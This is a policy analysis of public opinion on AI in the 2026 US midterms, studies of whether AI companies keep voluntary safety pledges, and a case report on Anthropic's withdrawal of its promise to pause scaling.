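Pollsters get very different numbers for how much AI matters to people's votes, depending on how they ask. Navigator Research, a pollster aligned with progressives, asked which issue was most important for Congress to prioritize in its *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026). *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey that let people call as many issues as they liked "very important". After the November 2026 congressional elections, the Los Angeles Times' *Republicans were punished in the midterms for Trump's economic policies, poll shows* (2026) reported how many voters in the AP Voter Poll called AI a "crucial" factor.

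| Poll in 2026 | Who answered | What they said about AI | Share | For comparison |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator Research, May | 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts | Most important issue for Congress | 1% | Government corruption: 15% |
| Pew, September–October | 3,917 registered voters | Very important to their vote | 44% | The economy: 84% |
| AP Voter Poll, November | About 100,000 midterm voters | Crucial factor | About 25% | High prices: about 50% |

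AI ranked eleventh of the sixteen issues in Pew's survey. It was very important to 54 percent of people supporting Democratic candidates and 34 percent of those supporting Republicans. The 1 percent figure probably understates the concern, since someone can care a great deal about AI and still put the price of food first. But voters face a similar choice in an election, because they have only one vote for each office.

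About six in ten voters in the AP Voter Poll said AI would do more to hurt society than help it. If voters who called AI crucial to their decision were no more negative than everyone else, about 15 percent of all voters both expected AI to do more harm than good and considered it crucial. The true share could be higher, because people who are worried about AI tend to care more about the issue. Even 15 percent could decide a close election if they were willing to switch parties, but many would presumably have voted for the same party anyway.

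Voters would also need to know which party to reward. In the AP-NORC poll, about four in ten adults trusted neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats and half of Republicans thought their own party was better at handling it. In July, 51 percent of Americans agreed with neither party's approach, according to Katie Couric Media's *The First Big Poll of the 2026 Midterms Has Landed*. A president who abandoned a safety threshold would lose few votes over it if the voters who objected saw no better choice on the ballot.

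### Data centres in the midterms

Voters had a clearer choice about data centres, the large buildings full of computers that train and run AI models. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) cites an NBC News exit poll in which 23 percent of voters called data centres crucial to their vote for Congress and another 33 percent called them a major factor. Seventy-six percent would oppose a new one in their community. Local ballot measures to halt construction passed by large margins.

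Democrats won control of Congress in the 2026 midterms. They also took the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia from Republicans, with candidates whose platforms included strict positions on data centres (PBS News, *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead*, 2026). Chow's *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (2026) reports that political action committees favouring faster AI development struggled to turn their spending into victories. An exit poll commissioned by the campaign group Climate Power gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on AI data centres among voters in battleground races (NJTODAY.NEWS, *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge*, 2026). Climate Power wants politicians to believe that the issue wins elections, so its figure deserves less weight than the broadcasters' polls.

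It is difficult to say how many votes data centres changed. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) reports that about four in ten voters named the economy as the country's most important issue and about three in ten named the state of democracy, which leaves about three in ten for all other issues. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans also opposed having a data centre nearby but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates, so for most of them this opposition did not outweigh party.

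The governor's race in Texas comes closer to a test of a broken promise. Greg Abbott, the Republican governor, had said that Texas would be the "epicenter of AI development". As opposition grew, he announced that the state would stop issuing permits for new data centres. Public Citizen, an advocacy group, then found that the state was still issuing some, and Texas shut down its automatic permit system. Abbott's Democratic opponent, Gina Hinojosa, said his pause was "in name only", promised a moratorium and won the election.

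Abbott may have lost mainly because of prices and an unpopular president, and voters who disliked data centres had reason to prefer Hinojosa whether or not Abbott kept his word. His loss therefore doesn't show how large the audience cost was. The case is unusual because voters learned of the breach. Outsiders could find out that the state was still issuing permits, and a rival candidate had a strong incentive to publicise it.

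Opposition to data centres is also a poor measure of support for safety thresholds. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* notes that many people connect data centres with higher electricity bills. A limit on data centres therefore seems to save voters money, while a pause on a popular model would take something away from them. A developer could also satisfy angry neighbours by building in another state, without changing how it tests its models.

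Politicians may still have learned to expect more trouble from voters over AI. In April, only 6 percent of the senior congressional staff surveyed for Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) expected AI or data centres to be among voters' three most important issues. If politicians now expect a heavier penalty for breaking promises on AI, the election has made those promises stronger, even if voters haven't changed their minds.

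### Whether support would outlast the limit

Support for a limit may also fall because the government adopts it. The political scientist Christopher Wlezien compared the public to a thermostat in a 1995 article on American government spending. He argued that people mostly judge policy relative to what they already have. If P\* is the amount of a policy that the public prefers and P is the amount it gets, its demand for more is

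R = P\* − P

When the government supplies more of a policy, public demand for further increases falls, even if the level people prefer stays the same. Wlezien found this pattern in American opinion on defence and social spending, where fewer people wanted further increases after spending rose.

Public support for stricter AI rules can fall once the rules are tightened, even if nobody changes their mind. Suppose regulation runs from 0 to 100 in strictness, voters' preferences are spread evenly along that scale, and the current rules are at 20. Eighty percent of voters then want stricter rules. If a new law moves the rules to 50, only half still do, and the other half want them looser. A politician who promised the law when 80 percent wanted stricter rules could soon face an opponent campaigning to weaken it. A law at 35 would leave 65 percent of voters against any loosening, so a government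 that wants its limit to last may do better to stop somewhat short of what the median voter wants.

AI polls don't yet show whether public demand for limits works like a thermostat, rising when the government does little. Worry has grown while the federal government has held back and the current administration opposes a slowdown, which fits that pattern. In the December Fox News poll, 63 percent of voters were extremely or very worried about AI, 7 points more than two years earlier. Bentley and Gallup found that nearly four in ten adults thought AI did more harm than good, up from 31 percent the year before, after two years of improving attitudes. But people could also have become more worried because AI systems became more capable, or because they had more experience with them. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that Americans' use of AI rose as their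 views of it worsened. The level of regulation people want (Wlezien's P\*) may have risen while the level they have (P) stayed low.

To tell these explanations apart, a pollster would need to ask the same relative question before and after a government tightened its rules. In June and July 2026, the Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026) asked whether the government had done too little, too much or about the right amount to regulate AI, which is a suitable question. If the share answering "too little" fell after a major AI law and the share answering "too much" rose, that would be the first good evidence of a thermostat. If only the "too little" share fell, the law would have satisfied people without turning them against it, and its supporters would have less to fear.

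### Which weakness the polls show

American support for limits on AI is broad but weak. Large majorities want caution, but few people vote on the issue, and nobody has measured well how many would accept a serious sacrifice for limits on AI. The public also disagrees with the president on AI, with 67 percent of adults in the AP-NORC poll disapproving of Donald Trump's handling of it. So most supporters of a federal threshold wouldn't punish a breach, and the president, who is best placed to uphold it, doesn't want it. Majority opposition to a limit is less common, but most Republicans would oppose one that depends on agreement with other countries.

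Evidence from Britain and the European Union is older and is a poor measure of how much people care. In a late 2024 survey of 3,513 British residents by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 72 percent said that laws and regulation would make them more comfortable with AI, up from 62 percent two years earlier. A Eurobarometer survey in spring 2024 found that 84 percent of people in the EU thought AI at work needed careful management. Both results suggest broad support, but people give up nothing by agreeing that something needs careful management. The EU would be a good place to test whether public demand for regulation falls as regulation increases, because it has since begun to apply its AI Act.

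In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83 percent of Chinese respondents said that AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 percent of Americans. Ipsos surveys people online, and its Chinese respondents are more urban and better educated than the country as a whole. People can also like AI products and still want strict rules for them, so the figure doesn't show that the Chinese public would oppose a safety threshold. Public opinion would matter less in China anyway, because voters there cannot remove a government that drops a threshold. A foreign government deciding whether to trust a Chinese promise would learn more from what Chinese officials stand to lose by breaking it than from polls.

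## Compliance counts: how many company pledges are kept

Several research groups have assessed whether AI companies keep their promises, each applying the same rules to every company it assessed. These compliance counts can show whether a broken pledge is typical or exceptional, which a single case cannot. The results depend heavily on what the researchers treat as a promise and what they accept as proof that a company kept it.

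### What the frameworks promise

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how AI companies manage risk, graded twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four equally weighted groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. On each criterion, a framework gets one of seven grades, from 0 percent if it omits the practice to 100 percent if its coverage is exemplary. A grade of 50 percent means it covers the practice in moderate detail but with important gaps.

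Anthropic came first with 34 percent, OpenAI second with 33, and Cohere last with 8. The median was 18. SaferAI's scores measure how fully a document describes good practice, not whether the company follows it. Rankings also change with what the graders include. AI Lab Watch, another scorecard, gave Google DeepMind 20 percent and Meta 5. SaferAI gave them 20 and 21 because it graded only the frameworks, not published safety research or reports on individual models. SaferAI had also helped G42, an Emirati company, write the framework that came third.

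Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and xAI shared the top grade of 50 percent for their policies on halting development. G42, Microsoft, Amazon, NVIDIA and Magic got 25 percent, Google DeepMind and Naver got 10 percent, and Cohere got 0 percent.

OpenAI and xAI tied for the highest grade, 50 percent, although their pledges differ greatly in wording. OpenAI promised to "halt" once a model reaches the critical level, whereas xAI wrote only that it "may" shut a system down, so it can decline to do so without breaking its word. SaferAI's rules grade "we may consider" lower than "we will", but the two companies still tied, apparently because OpenAI lost marks for not addressing the withdrawal of models already in use.

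The halt policy also counts for very little in the total. It makes up 20 percent of a subgroup, which makes up 65 percent of one of the four main groups, so its share of the overall score is

0.20 × 0.65 × 0.25 = 3.25 percent

Anthropic removed its unilateral pause promise in February 2026, too late to affect the grading. If it had scored 0 on this criterion and the same on everything else, its overall score would have fallen from 34 percent to about 32. Someone who looked only at the overall score would hardly notice that the document had lost its most demanding promise.

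Changes in wording are easier to see when a company publishes two versions. xAI and Google DeepMind both revised their frameworks during the evaluation.

| Company and subject | Earlier wording | Later wording |
|---|---|---|
| xAI, contacting law enforcement | Commits to notify "immediately" | "we may notify" |
| xAI, outside testing of safeguards | Commits to it | No commitment remains |
| Google DeepMind, revising the argument that a model is safe | "will be updated through red-teaming and revisions to our threat models" | "may be updated if deemed necessary" |
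| Google DeepMind, models that speed up AI research | "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" |

SaferAI found no clear justification for these changes, though it accepts that a company might weaken its public wording while maintaining or improving its internal practice. The timing of xAI's revision makes a charitable reading harder. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, and the model's results on cyberattack tests exceeded specific thresholds in the February draft of the company's framework. The final version, published in August, omitted those thresholds, so Grok 4 did not exceed any threshold in that version.

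All twelve developers scored 0 on promising not to interfere with what outside evaluators report, a promise that embedded evaluators would need.

A developer that copied the best provision available for each criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median, so companies could word their policies much more strongly. However, for 16 of the 65 criteria, the best provision came from a company outside the five leading developers. SaferAI suggests that these companies may find it easier to publish ambitious promises because they face less pressure to keep them.

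### What signers of the White House pledges did

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), Wang, Huang and colleagues looked for evidence of what companies had done to meet their commitments. Seven companies made eight commitments to the White House in July 2023. Eight more companies signed that September, and Apple signed in July 2024. None of the commitments requires a company to stop training or withhold a model, so even full compliance would be little evidence that a company would keep a promise to pause.

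The researchers divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no items, which gave 480 scores across the sixteen companies. A company earned a point only if its own public documents showed by the end of 2024 that it had done what the item described. Leaks and press reports did not count. Two researchers scored every item separately and agreed on 363 of the 480, or 76 percent, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Many disagreements arose because the commitments were vague.

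The average score was 53.3 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent and Apple lowest with 13, although Apple had signed only five months before the cut-off. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69.0 percent, and those that signed that September averaged 44.6. Recalculating from the item-by-item scores gives the same three averages.

Signing early probably doesn't explain the gap between the groups. Six of the seven early signers belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association that works on safety, and those six averaged 74.4 percent. The seventh, Inflection, scored 36.7 percent, below the average for the later group. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signers' business practices already fitted the commitments better. In that case the pledge mostly attracted companies that were already likely to comply, as von Stein argued a monetary treaty had done with governments.

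| Commitment | Average score | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Label AI-made audio and images | 92% | Companies that make neither could still get full marks |
| Report publicly on models | 64% | All 16 described capabilities; 5 reported safety evaluations |
| Research risks to society | 55% | 2 showed that they had empowered their trust and safety teams |
| Share information on risks | 53% | All 16 joined a forum; 2 shared non-public information with government |
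| Test models by trying to make them misbehave | 35% | 2 covered every risk on the list |
| Apply AI to society's greatest challenges | 35% | None met the item on helping citizens understand AI |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 scored zero |
| Protect model weights | 23% | 10 scored zero |

Companies did best where keeping the pledge suited them or required nothing. Describing what a model can do helps sell it, and all sixteen companies did so, but only five reported safety evaluations, which can put customers off. Half the companies made no audio or image models, so the labelling pledge required nothing of them. The other half still averaged about 84 percent on labelling, partly because many follow a shared industry standard. Without the labelling commitment, the overall average would drop from 53 to 47 percent.

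Cost doesn't explain every low score. A large technology company can easily afford to pay outsiders who find flaws, and it has good reason to advertise the rewards, but half the companies scored zero on this. The score for protecting model weights may be too low, because a company that fully described its defences would help thieves. It is also uncertain, because Wang and colleagues give an average of 17 percent in their summary and 23 percent in their results. The averages differ because Palantir gets zero in one place and full marks in another. Protecting weights has the lowest average either way.

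A method that relies on public documents cannot distinguish a company that did nothing from one that did the work privately. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama et al., 2026) relays reports that the Chinese developer DeepSeek tested its models for self-replication and cyberattack abilities but did not publish the results. DeepSeek was one of seventeen Chinese companies that had pledged in December 2024 to assess their models before release. Under the White House scoring rules, it would get no credit for those tests. Secrecy is a failing if the aim is to let an audience punish breaches, but it is weak evidence that a company broke its pledge.

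Vague promises also earn as many points as precise ones. "Protecting children" counts as one item, and so does restricting access to model weights to staff who need it. Meta earned the first point for working with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. Wang and colleagues gave credit for constructive steps even when a company also acted against them. This rule is consistent, but it lets a company earn points without accepting any real limit.

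### Who published a framework after Seoul

Compliance with the promise developers made in Seoul in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks is easier to count, because a company either publishes one or does not. SaferAI's *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* lists ten of the sixteen original signers as having done so by the time of its evaluation: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, OpenAI and xAI. It lists Inflection, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI as not having done so, and IBM and Samsung appear on neither list. Of the four other companies that had made the same commitment, Magic and NVIDIA had published a framework, while 01.AI and Minimax had not.

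About six in ten signers therefore kept the promise, including most of the best-known American developers. But a company could keep it by publishing almost any framework. Cohere counts as having kept it even though its framework scored 8 percent overall and 0 for a halt policy. xAI also counts, although SaferAI reports that the company released Grok 4 without the evaluation results it had committed to share. More recent frameworks are weaker evidence that companies keep voluntary promises, because California has required large developers to publish and follow one since January 2026.

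### When the deadline passes

Corporate climate targets usually have a deadline, when anyone can ask whether the company met them. *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2025) followed 1,041 companies with emissions targets that ended in 2020. It used data from CDP, which runs the largest collection of companies' climate disclosures, and included only targets that ran for more than three years and covered at least 80 percent of a company's direct emissions or of the emissions from the energy it buys.

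By their count, 633 companies (60.8 percent) met their targets and 88 (8.5 percent) failed. The targets of the other 320 (30.7 percent) disappeared, meaning the companies stopped reporting on them before 2021 without having met them. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) gives the example of Finnair. In 2020, the airline's financial statements did not mention its target for that year, and it had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

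A target can disappear for reasons other than failure. Some companies replaced a 2020 target with a more ambitious one, and on average the companies whose targets disappeared cut emissions about as much as those that met theirs. The pandemic explains few of the disappearances, since only 15 percent happened in 2020. Where a company had promised an absolute cut, Jiang and colleagues could check its reported emissions against the target, and 63.2 percent of these companies would have missed it. If that share applied to all 320 companies whose targets disappeared, about 202 would have missed their targets in addition to the 88 known to have failed, raising the failure rate from 8.5 to 28 percent.

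The number of known failures can therefore be very misleading. Only two energy companies are known to have failed, but about 39 percent of the sector's targets disappeared, the highest share of any industry.

Hardly anyone noticed the failures. Twelve companies issued press releases about meeting their targets, but none announced a missed target that way. Jiang and colleagues found sustainability reports for 78 of the 88 companies that failed, and only 26 of the reports acknowledged the failure. The media covered only three of the 88, FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear, all of which had admitted the failure. Journalists were following up companies' own disclosures, so a company could avoid bad publicity by keeping quiet.

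Companies that failed also had no statistically significant drop in share price, media sentiment or environmental ratings compared with companies that succeeded, and no significant increase in shareholder proposals. With only 88 failures, the tests could have missed a small penalty. More importantly, most of the audiences did not know about the failures, so the results are weak evidence of how informed audiences would react. In the days around headlines about missed targets at FedEx and Kraft Heinz, the companies' shares fell by 4.2 and 5.8 percent respectively, after adjusting for normal returns, and both companies received environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Two companies are far too few to settle the question, but these cases are consistent with audiences punishing a breach when they hear about it.

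Media sentiment and environmental ratings improved significantly after companies announced targets, but share prices didn't move. Investors may have discounted the promises from the start, as the public does in Kydland and Prescott's inflation model, while journalists and rating agencies rewarded the announcements and rarely checked the results. This is a simple case of the commitment problem, because a company that cares about its reputation has more reason to announce a target than to meet it.

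Better monitoring seems to help, though the evidence is only a correlation. Companies that received more media coverage on emissions met their targets more often, and fewer of their targets disappeared. But companies in countries that required environmental disclosure had a lower success rate, because more of their targets disappeared. Jiang and colleagues suggest that these companies may be under more pressure to meet their targets, which would make quietly dropping one less damaging than missing it. They also suggest that companies elsewhere may report success less accurately. A disclosure rule for AI developers should therefore cover old promises as well as current ones, so that a company has to account for any threshold it removes.

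*Net Zero Stocktake 2025* (2025) is more optimistic, describing rollbacks of net-zero targets as the exception despite political pushback. But a company loses little in 2025 by keeping a 2050 target on its website. The 2020 targets are a harder test because their deadline has passed, though even those results may overstate how well companies in general keep their pledges. The companies that set 2020 targets were larger and had better environmental records than others reporting to CDP, and all the results relied on self-reported data.

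An AI safety threshold could disappear even more easily than a climate target. A model might reach the threshold next month or never, so there is no set date when people would notice that the threshold was gone. Jiang and colleagues propose fixed dates for announcing emissions results, like companies' earnings dates. An AI developer could similarly report twice a year on every threshold it has ever published, including those it has since changed or removed.

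### Counting promises that nobody tested

If-then commitments also pose a problem that climate targets don't, because many of them never come due. Suppose developers make 100 such commitments, models reach the trigger in ten cases, and the developers act as promised in four of those. A researcher who counts the 90 untriggered commitments as kept will report 94 percent compliance, but people relying on a threshold to protect them need the rate among triggered commitments, which is 40 percent. The White House scores for labelling contain a similar error, since companies that made no audio or images received credit for labelling them.

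Even when a pledge's conditions are met and the developer holds back, the pledge may not be the reason. The developer might have delayed a dangerous model anyway because it feared lawsuits, lacked computing power or had engineers who refused to release it. Wang and colleagues can't rule this out for the White House commitments. Their automated search for evidence went back to the start of 2023, about six months before the first companies signed, so a company could earn points for something it was already doing. The researchers recommend that signers publish a report, perhaps after six months, on what they changed because of the pledge, though companies would have an incentive to exaggerate.

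A more convincing study would record what each company does before it signs, follow similar companies that never sign, and compare how both groups change. It would also give most weight to cases where keeping the promise meant losing money or falling behind a rival. Few pause promises have reached that point, so an average would mean little, and following individual companies through the decision gives better evidence.

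## Case report: Anthropic's promise to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's promise to pause is unusually well documented. The company made it in September 2023, repeated it in three revisions, and withdrew it in February 2026, before any model had required a pause. Later that year, the company held back some of its work even though it had withdrawn the promise.

### The promise of 2023

Anthropic (2023) built the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, around AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each ASL is a set of safeguards for models at a given level of danger, loosely modelled on the US government's biosafety levels for handling pathogens. The company's models in 2023 needed only ASL-2. A model would need ASL-3 if, for example, it substantially raised the risk of someone using it to cause a catastrophe on the scale of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars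 in damage.

Anthropic wrote in its policy that following this scheme "implies that we commit to pause the scaling" of its models, or delay their release, whenever its safeguards fell behind. Its announcement likewise said that the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training". But the policy also said "We commit to pause training" before a model outgrew the security measures in place. People later argued about whether the company had promised to pause or only implied it, though the explicit commitment in the policy is hard to read as anything but a promise.

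The policy also required the company to test its models every three months, and whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold. Effective compute measures the computing power that went into a model, adjusted for improvements in training methods. The tests were meant to give a warning well before a model became dangerous, with the danger beginning at about six times the effective compute that triggered the warning. A model that only just avoided the warning at one test could grow to almost four times that level by the next, which would still leave time to stop.

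Anthropic promised to stop training and investigate if a test gave a warning before the next level's safeguards were ready. If the test had been too cautious, the company could write a better one and resume training. Otherwise it had to wait for the safeguards. If the model had already passed the danger threshold, the company would lock down its weights and consider deleting them.

Other provisions made the promise look serious. Anthropic committed to managing its finances so that it could afford a pause, and described the ASL-3 requirements as "difficult, binding constraints". It also ruled out the excuse that rivals' models were just as dangerous, because accepting it could start a race to the bottom. The only exception was for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state scaling up its AI so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. Even then, Anthropic would consult governments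 before loosening its limits and make its case in public as far as possible.

### Looser rules under the same headline

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) described the company's framework as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards. Both 2025 versions began with the same sentence, but the rules that followed it changed.

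In October 2024, Anthropic disclosed that its latest tests had finished three days after the three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months because rushing made the tests worse. It also admitted that its tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold margin, which its methods could not predict with confidence. The new version of its policy no longer specified a margin. The company deserves some credit for reporting these lapses, which outsiders would probably never have discovered, but it responded to the missed deadline by relaxing the rule.

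The escape clause became much wider at the same time. The 2023 clause had required something close to a world emergency. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, reports that a footnote now let the company lower its safeguards if another developer passed one of its thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. In return, Anthropic would invest significantly in persuading the American government to regulate the risk.

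In March 2025, Anthropic dropped its promise to define the tests for each level before building models at the level below. In May, it narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer required protection against theft by employees who had, or could request, access to the systems that process model weights, or by employees whom a state had compromised. It said the main danger at ASL-3 came from large numbers of users getting around a model's refusals, and much less from a few employees stealing the weights.

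That same month, Anthropic activated the ASL-3 safeguards for the first time. The explanation may be sound, but when a company relaxes a standard in the month it has to meet it, outsiders can't easily tell whether new evidence or convenience prompted the change.

The activation counts in the company's favour because it kept an if-then commitment. Anthropic could no longer make a strong case that its models were too weak to help someone build a biological weapon, so it applied the heavier safeguards as a precaution. These included classifiers, separate AI systems that screen users' requests and the model's answers for dangerous content. Anthropic (2026) later credited the policy with pushing it to develop the classifiers, and said it had implemented the whole standard at reasonable cost. However, the company had not needed a long pause to keep this commitment.

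Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still included the promise to pause. The company would stop training any model as capable as one that needed ASL-3 security until that security was in place. It would also withdraw a released model if interim measures could not make it safe enough.

### Version 3.0

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its entire *Responsible Scaling Policy* with Version 3.0. The new version separates the steps the company plans to take regardless of what its rivals do from those it thinks the whole industry should take. Many of the most demanding safeguards moved into the second group.

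| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready | "we commit to pause the scaling", or delay release (2023) | Of the industry-wide safeguards: "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" |
| A rival's model is just as dangerous | Not an excuse (2023) | Can help to justify going ahead, if the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust approve |
| Security against theft by states | Required once AI dramatically speeds up AI development (2025) | Recommended for the whole industry |
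| Preparing for a pause | "manage our plans and finances to support a pause" (2023) | No equivalent |
| Future safety work | Safeguards that each new threshold would require (2025) | "not hard commitments but rather public goals" |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a body with no financial stake in Anthropic that can appoint some of the company's directors. The public goals in the last row are part of a new Frontier Safety Roadmap, and Anthropic grades its own progress against it. The company also promised to publish a Risk Report every three to six months, covering its released models and some of those it uses internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead partly by pointing to competitors, it must explain the comparison in the report and describe what it has done to encourage regulation.

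Williams and Freund point out that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in operation, and that it still promises to maintain ASL-3 protections regardless of what competitors do. The main change is that the company now starts from a lower standard and raises it if rivals do better or if it has a clear lead, whereas before it started from a high standard and could lower it if rivals fell short.

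An appendix sets out when competitors' conduct would oblige the company to do more.

| What Anthropic must know | What it promises | Limit on the promise |
|---|---|---|
| It has a "highly capable" model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | To delay development and release until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Ends when Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead |
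| Strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, now or soon, can make that argument | To delay until its own protection is at least as good as theirs | A single careless competitor cancels it |
| Strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Does not require any delay |

The first two promises leave many situations uncovered. Amodei has said that the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a clear lead will be unusual. The second promise applies only if Anthropic has strong evidence about every relevant competitor. If there were four competitors, and Anthropic had an independent 70 percent chance of getting that evidence about each, it would have evidence about all four only 24 percent of the time. Anthropic acknowledges that it will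 often lack the information to know whether either promise applies. In the most likely case, a close race in which at least one rival is careless or secretive, the appendix does not require Anthropic to wait.

Anthropic revised the document three more times by the end of May. Version 3.1 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), effective on 2 April, clarified what counts as "highly capable". The February text had described a model that could compress two years of AI progress into one. Under the new text, the term applies if either Anthropic's models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because AI is doing the research. If progress normally amounts to a ninefold gain in a year, doubling its speed means an 81-fold gain in a year (9 × 9), which is far more demanding than doubling each researcher's output.

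Anthropic described this as a clarification that did not significantly change the policy. But some readers had thought that doubling researchers' productivity would be enough to trigger the appendix's duties to delay, which would then have begun earlier.

Version 3.1 also states that Anthropic remains free to pause whenever it thinks this appropriate, even if the policy does not require it. Nobody had disputed this, and the statement does not help customers or rivals predict when the company would pause.

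Later changes strengthened outside scrutiny a little but did not restore the promise to pause. Version 3.2, in April, let the Trust request external reviews of Risk Reports and approve the reviewers. The update of 26 May revised the threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons and how the company reports on individual models between Risk Reports.

### The company's reasons

Anthropic gave three reasons for the rewrite: its tests had been less conclusive than it expected, the political climate in Washington had turned against regulation, and one company alone might not be able to achieve the safeguards needed for more dangerous models. RAND, a research institute, has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers and judges it "currently not possible".

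These rested on an argument about competition. Anthropic argued that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research. The company added that this situation "has not yet arisen". Rivals had followed it part of the way, with eleven other companies publishing similar frameworks. Anthropic dropped its promise because it expected competitors to race ahead during a pause.

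Some of these reasons are better than others. Anthropic had known since 2023 that it had competitors, and had rejected in writing the excuse that their models were equally dangerous. It had also recognised that some later safeguards might be beyond any single company, but had hoped that governments would be helping by then. The problem with the tests came closer to being new evidence. By 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't show that the risk was low, but a long laboratory trial had not clearly shown that the risk was high either. A company that paused on such evidence would struggle to persuade others to join it.

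The same uncertainty affected the lower of Anthropic's two thresholds for automated AI research. Two weeks before the rewrite, the company announced that its newest model, Claude Opus 4.6, did not cross this threshold, but that ruling it out was becoming more difficult and subjective. Version 3.0 removed the threshold. Crossing it would not have forced a pause, though the timing of the removal looks suspicious. Anthropic would have needed ASL-3 security, which it already had, and a written case that it had dealt with the risk of a model pursuing goals of its own. It had just published a report on much the same risk. The higher threshold required protection against theft by states, and could have stopped development for a long time.

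Holden Karnofsky, whose 2024 primer appeared earlier and who has since joined Anthropic, led the work on version 3.0. He argues that such policies were meant to make companies work harder on safeguards and to give legislators something to copy, and that a long voluntary pause was never a main aim. In his view, a promise works best when it sets an ambitious but achievable target, and making it hard for users to get around a model's refusals turned out to be one. An unachievable target gives staff a reason to argue that the model is not dangerous. He also thinks that a lone pause in the current political climate would make the company look alarmist and help its competitors recruit staff and raise money.

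The point about incentives is the most convincing part of this defence. A threshold that would shut down the business gives everyone who interprets the test results a reason to find that the model is below it. Removing that penalty should make the company's risk assessments more honest, but it also removes the main consequence of finding a high risk. Under version 3.0, the company could report that the risk was high and go ahead anyway, if it explained why and the required people approved.

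Williams and Freund compare the three choices the company had. It could keep the promise and pause, keep the promise and use the escape clause, or drop the promise openly. They prefer the third, partly because a company relying on the escape clause would be tempted to claim that its model added little to the danger. They were negative about the new policy at first but became more positive after studying it.

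Similarly, in the survey experiments, a respectable explanation removed much of the penalty for a broken promise. But Williams and Freund had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, so they had less trust to lose than people who had believed the promise.

### People who had believed it

Some of those people were angry. One critic recalls more than a dozen conversations in which Anthropic employees told him the policy tied the company to the mast, as Ulysses had himself tied before passing the Sirens. He says they presented it as the firm commitment he should hold the company to, unlike vaguer promises about not speeding up the race. Other critics say people made career decisions because they expected the company to pause if the danger became too great.

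This testimony is about private conversations, and nobody can check most of it. Karnofsky replied that he couldn't recall seeing staff make such promises, and had seen few specific examples of who promised what to whom. He accepts that the original policy gave too strong an impression of a unilateral commitment, and the published texts support the critics on this. A reader in 2023 could see "commit" beside "pause", and would have had to give a lot of weight to the provision for future updates to conclude that the company might remove both.

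Karnofsky's defence is that everyone knew the policy would evolve. Critics had expected Anthropic to change its tests and safeguards as the science improved, but not to drop the pause. The 2023 text also supports the critics, because Anthropic wrote that it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a new safety level or modifying a set of tests.

Other critics conclude more broadly that nobody should rely on any AI developer's promise to pause, because Anthropic had emphasized safety more than most of its rivals and still withdrew its promise. They argue that if a company can change its promise whenever its leaders think keeping it would be a mistake, then it was only ever going to pause if its leaders wanted to.

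That conclusion is too strong to apply to everything in a safety framework. Anthropic kept its ASL-3 promise, and the promise seems to have changed what its engineers worked on. But the conclusion is much harder to dispute for a promise to pause. Anthropic withdrew that promise through its normal procedure, with its board's approval, when it faced no emergency. Outsiders have no reason to expect a different result from another developer unless it is bound by more than a sincere intention and a published document.

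Williams and Freund also worry that other companies will cite Anthropic's example to weaken their own promises, without adding anything like the Risk Reports. Many of those companies modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's.

### What the reversal cost

No audience is known to have imposed a heavy penalty on Anthropic, but the evidence is too poor to show that there wasn't one.

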